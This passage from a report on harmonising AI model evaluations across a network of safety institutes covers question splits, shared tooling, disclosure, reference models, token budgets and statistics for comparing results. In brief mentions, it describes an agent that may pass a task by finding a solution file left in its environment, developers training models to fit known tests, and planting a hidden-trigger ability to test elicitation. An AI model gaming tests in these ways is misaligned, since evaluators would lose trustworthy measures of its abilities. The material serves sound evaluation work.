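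An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability, because the best result is partly luck. The NAAIMES guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 questions, the final set might contain 25, and a score of 50% on that set would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, which would hide most differences between partners. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so a network with a small benchmark could reserve more questions for the final score.

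NAAIMES also suggests checking whether a server is running a degraded version of a model by comparing results on the exploratory questions with published scores. This check is weak with only five questions. If the published score is 80%, an undegraded model would still get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. A partner would need far more questions to distinguish a faulty server from bad luck.

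The guide does not cover safeguard testing, problems specific to testing agents, or how to interpret results. The joint exercises of 2025 dealt mainly with agents and with safeguards in different languages, so the guide would have settled only some of the institutes' disagreements. According to AISI, members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

Much of the guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026. The draft is for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and it includes a section on analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary, so evaluators can choose how much of it to follow. NIST has since drafted guidance on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they would otherwise find harder. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February, so partners can't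 yet treat it as settled.

With written guidance alone, each evaluator still writes its own code, which introduces differences. Shared software removes many of them. AISI's Inspect gives models their tasks, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs, and a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR has built its evaluation platform on it. Although AISI is promoting its own product, Apollo's decision is good evidence that Inspect is useful, because replacing a working system takes effort.

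AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, explains how to build the infrastructure around that framework. It covers running tests, isolating them, managing and auditing calls to companies' models, giving researchers computers and data, and hosting large open models. A new partner could copy the parts it needs. This would make partners' logs easier to compare, but each partner would still choose its own prompts, budget and number of attempts.

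Evaluators who share software can also adopt its defaults without noticing. When an agent's work outgrows the model's context window, Inspect can replace the earlier part with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect's default method for this. If such summaries tend to lose a crucial detail, every evaluator who keeps the default will record the same failure.

Evaluators' results can also differ because they work under different conditions. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a standard for those conditions, AEF-1, along with a network of independent evaluators. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires access, computing power, enough time, freedom to choose methods and present findings, and openness about methods. An evaluator with three days and a strict usage cap could follow NIST's draft perfectly and still miss an ability that another evaluator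 finds in three weeks. AEF-1 makes that difference in conditions visible. But two evaluators could both meet the standard and still report different scores, because it doesn't set prompts or budgets. It also does little to help an evaluator that can't get access.

### What evaluators should disclose

Partners can explain a difference only if each knows what the other did. In its post for ISED, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, it wants them to state:

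- what the evaluation is for and which uses of the model it covers
- what they measured and how, including any instructions to human scorers or an automated judge
- the model's version and settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

These details can explain differences in results that the model didn't cause. ISED gives the example of a benchmark asking who the prime minister of Canada is. If two partners ran it, one before an election and one after, they could mark the same answer differently unless they recorded when the questions and answers were written.

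ISED suggests describing how experts wrote and checked secret questions, perhaps with invented examples. It also recommends holding some questions back as a control. If a model scored 80% on the published questions and 60% on similar unpublished ones, it may have seen the published ones in training. The held-back questions need to be as hard as the published ones, which an evaluator can check by testing a model trained before publication.

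Evaluators will rightly withhold jailbreaks and dangerous questions from public reports, so a hub needs more than those reports contain. A partner should therefore give the hub, or another cleared partner, the result of every run on every task. According to NAAIMES, the logs must come with the model version and hosting company, the exact version of the code, the prompts, the settings and the scoring configuration. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators keep the automated judge's logs.

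A standard report form would make omissions easier to spot, but AISI says the Network's members and the companies they consulted could not agree on how flexible it should be. A reasonable compromise would standardize the fields for versions, settings and uncertainty, and let evaluators describe their purpose and methods in their own words.

### A routine for the network

No AI network has yet tried the full routine below, but most of its parts have precedents in the older consortia or the joint exercises.

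Every partner would run a fixed core of shared items and add its own local items. The network would compare partners only on the core, where each would report two results. The first would come from a run with the shared prompts, tools and settings, and would show whether the partners' set-ups produce matching results. The second would come from the partner's own best attempt at elicitation, scored by the same rules. A partner with better elicitation methods should score higher on the second, and the others could learn from those methods.

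The core items have to change as they leak or become too easy. If the hub replaced them all at once, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a weaker model. Replacing a quarter each round would let partners still compare results on the other three-quarters.

Partners with less money can take part without running every task to the largest budget. Each log records when a run succeeded, so one long run also gives the result at every smaller budget:

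score at t tokens = runs that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all runs

If 30 of the hub's 100 runs succeed within one million tokens and 45 within ten million, a partner limited to one million tokens per run should compare its success rate with the hub's 30%. This works as long as the agent doesn't adjust its pace to fit a token limit it knows about.

The network also needs a rule for deciding when a budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly the score was still rising at the limit:

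remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below one point was classed as weak. If a model scores 50% with five million tokens and 52% with ten million, its score is still growing by about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The partner should then report 52% as a minimum or raise the token limit.

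Everyone would also run the same frozen reference model. It should be an open-weight model, so that partners can keep identical copies and confirm that nobody has altered them. If one partner's score for the reference model drops while the others' stay the same, that partner's set-up has probably changed. The hub shouldn't correct the partner's other scores by adding the lost points, because a fault can affect one model more than another.

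Tests on an old reference model can miss some faults in a partner's setup. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller token budgets than most of the later ones. A partner that set its token limit too low might get a normal score for an old reference model but badly underestimate a new one. The network should therefore replace the reference model regularly and run the old and new ones together for at least one round.

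Blind proficiency tests, like those for influenza laboratories, would check the people as well as the equipment. If the hub planted 20 harmful transcripts in a partner's normal work, a scorer who misses 30% of harmful responses would almost certainly miss at least one. A scorer who misses 10% would have a 12% chance of a perfect score, so the hub would need to combine several rounds to detect scorers who are only slightly lenient. The hub could test elicitation by training an open model to reveal an ability only after a certain kind of prompt, then checking which partners find it.

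The hub would have to keep these items away from developers as well as partners. NIST (2026) has launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment, with common scoring. A network could protect its core items in a similar way, at least when testing models it can run itself.

When each partner checks the automated judge in its own language, the sample also has to include enough unacceptable responses. NAAIMES recommends a representative sample, but if 10% of responses are unacceptable, a sample of 300 will contain only about 30 of them. If the judge catches 24, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The hub could ask people to read extra responses that look suspicious, as long as it reports those separately.

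The representative sample can also correct the total. NAAIMES mentions a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge rejects 10% of all responses, but on the sample it rejects 9% and people reject 16%, the 7-point difference is added to the judge's overall rate, giving a corrected rate of 17%. The correction applies only to the language, kind of task and version of the judge used in the sample, so a partner has to repeat it when any of them changes.

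Partners can use version numbers to see which results are comparable. Under the scheme NAAIMES describes, going from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 means a bug fix, 1.1.0 means an addition or adjustment, and 2.0.0 means a significant change to the design. Even a bug fix can change scores. For example, if renaming a missing file turns four failed attempts into successes, partners should rerun the affected task before comparing old results with new ones.

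Finally, the network could authorise partners for different kinds of work according to what they have shown they can do.

| Level | Work | What the partner must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score responses in its own languages | Accurate scoring of planted transcripts |
| 2 | Run the core on public models | A reference-model score in line with other partners' |
| 3 | Test models before release | Success in finding a hidden ability, and the developer's agreement |
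| 4 | Test for the most dangerous abilities | A secure site, and clearance to hold the material |

Authorisation should apply to one field at a time, so a partner could be at level 4 in cybersecurity and level 1 in biology. It should lapse unless the partner keeps passing the tests. The hub could use the levels to keep out a critic or a rival, so a committee it doesn't control should set the criteria and hear appeals. The hub should take the same tests as its partners.

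### Checking a 12-point gap

Suppose the hub's 40% and the partner's 52% each come from 200 runs. The standard error of the difference between two rates is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With these figures, the standard error of the gap is √(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200), or about five percentage points. Dividing the 12-point gap by the unrounded standard error gives a z of about 2.4. If both set-ups had the same true success rate and all the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time, which is rare enough to warrant an investigation.

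The runs are probably not independent, however. Suppose each side made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. A model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again, so the tenth attempt adds much less information than an attempt at a new task would. If the hub and the partner drew different tasks from the same pool, they should multiply the variance by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, and the 200 runs give as much information as about 54 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 9.5 points and z falls to 1.3, so the partner may simply have drawn easier tasks.

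If both sides used the same 20 tasks, neither had an easier set, so the original z of 2.4 is a reasonable test of whether their set-ups give different results on those tasks. But it overstates the evidence that they would differ on others. The partner had 24 more successes than the hub, which could all come from three tasks, with eight extra successes on each and identical results on the other 17. In that case, the standard error calculated from the 20 per-task differences is about 6.6 points, and the gap is only 1.8 times as large. The set-ups probably do differ on those three tasks, but there is much less reason to think the partner's method is better in general.

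NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, takes a more formal approach, using a mixed model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each AI model. NIST tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to NIST, the results also show how much of the variation comes from the questions, which would help a hub decide whether to pay for more tasks or more attempts.

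When the hub and a partner investigate a gap between their results, they should start with the checks that take the least work. They can compare model versions, code and settings from their records, then look for refusals and broken tools on the tasks where their results differ most. Next, one panel can rescore both sets of transcripts without knowing which side produced them. If the gap shrinks from 12 points to four, differences in scoring accounted for eight of those points. To explain the rest, each side can run a few tasks with the other's prompts and harness.

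The investigation may show that the hub was wrong. The organisers of an influenza panel know what is in the tube, but nobody knows a new model's true ability, and the hub's score is only one estimate of it. If the partner's extra successes are genuine, 52% is the better measure of what the model can do. But an agent may, for example, have found a solution file that the partner left in the test environment, so someone has to read the transcripts before the network adopts the higher figure.

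A hub that makes many comparisons will raise false alarms. If it compares nine partners with itself on five measures each, about two of the 45 comparisons will have a z beyond 2 in either direction by chance. The hub could reread the logs when z reaches 2, and reconsider a partner's authorisation only when z reaches 3 or gaps recur. A small z doesn't prove that two partners agree, because each side would need about 1,500 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

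### Whether common methods hold back the science

A network that requires all its members to test the same way may settle on its methods too early and spread any mistake to all of them. For example, if the Network had required members to cap token budgets at 2.5 million in July 2025, when larger budgets seemed to bring little benefit, every member would have underestimated the models of 2026.

Methods are already spreading from a few sources. NIST said in February 2026 that the Network's emerging consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. That draft was a sensible starting point because NIST has long experience of measurement and asked for public comment, but a mistake in it could now reach ten institutes and the evaluators they advise. Several leading evaluators also rely on Inspect, so they are more likely to make the same errors.

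ISED is also concerned that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A developer that knows exactly how every institute will test its model can train the model for those tests. NIST is developing a framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

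These are good reasons to keep the core small, but not to drop it. McFadyen and colleagues could measure the effect of token budgets because they used the same harness and prompts for every model. If each of ten partners had used its own harness and prompts, nobody could have told whether a higher score came from the budget, the prompts or the model. Evaluators need some common methods to find out whether a new method is better.

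The network can also standardise how partners set the token limit instead of the limit itself. A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens goes out of date, so partners could raise the limit for each new model until its score stops rising. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". This procedure could be expensive for a model whose score keeps rising, so partners would still need permission to stop early and report the score as a minimum.

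Each partner reports two results on the core, one using the shared method and one using its own, which would show when the shared method is worse. If several partners' own methods beat the shared prompts by ten points, the hub should change the prompts. Partners need time to experiment with their own methods, so if they have ten days of access to a model, the network should limit the core to perhaps two or three. A mistake in the shared scoring rules would affect both results, so comparing them would not reveal it. This is another reason for one partner to keep its own prompts and scoring.
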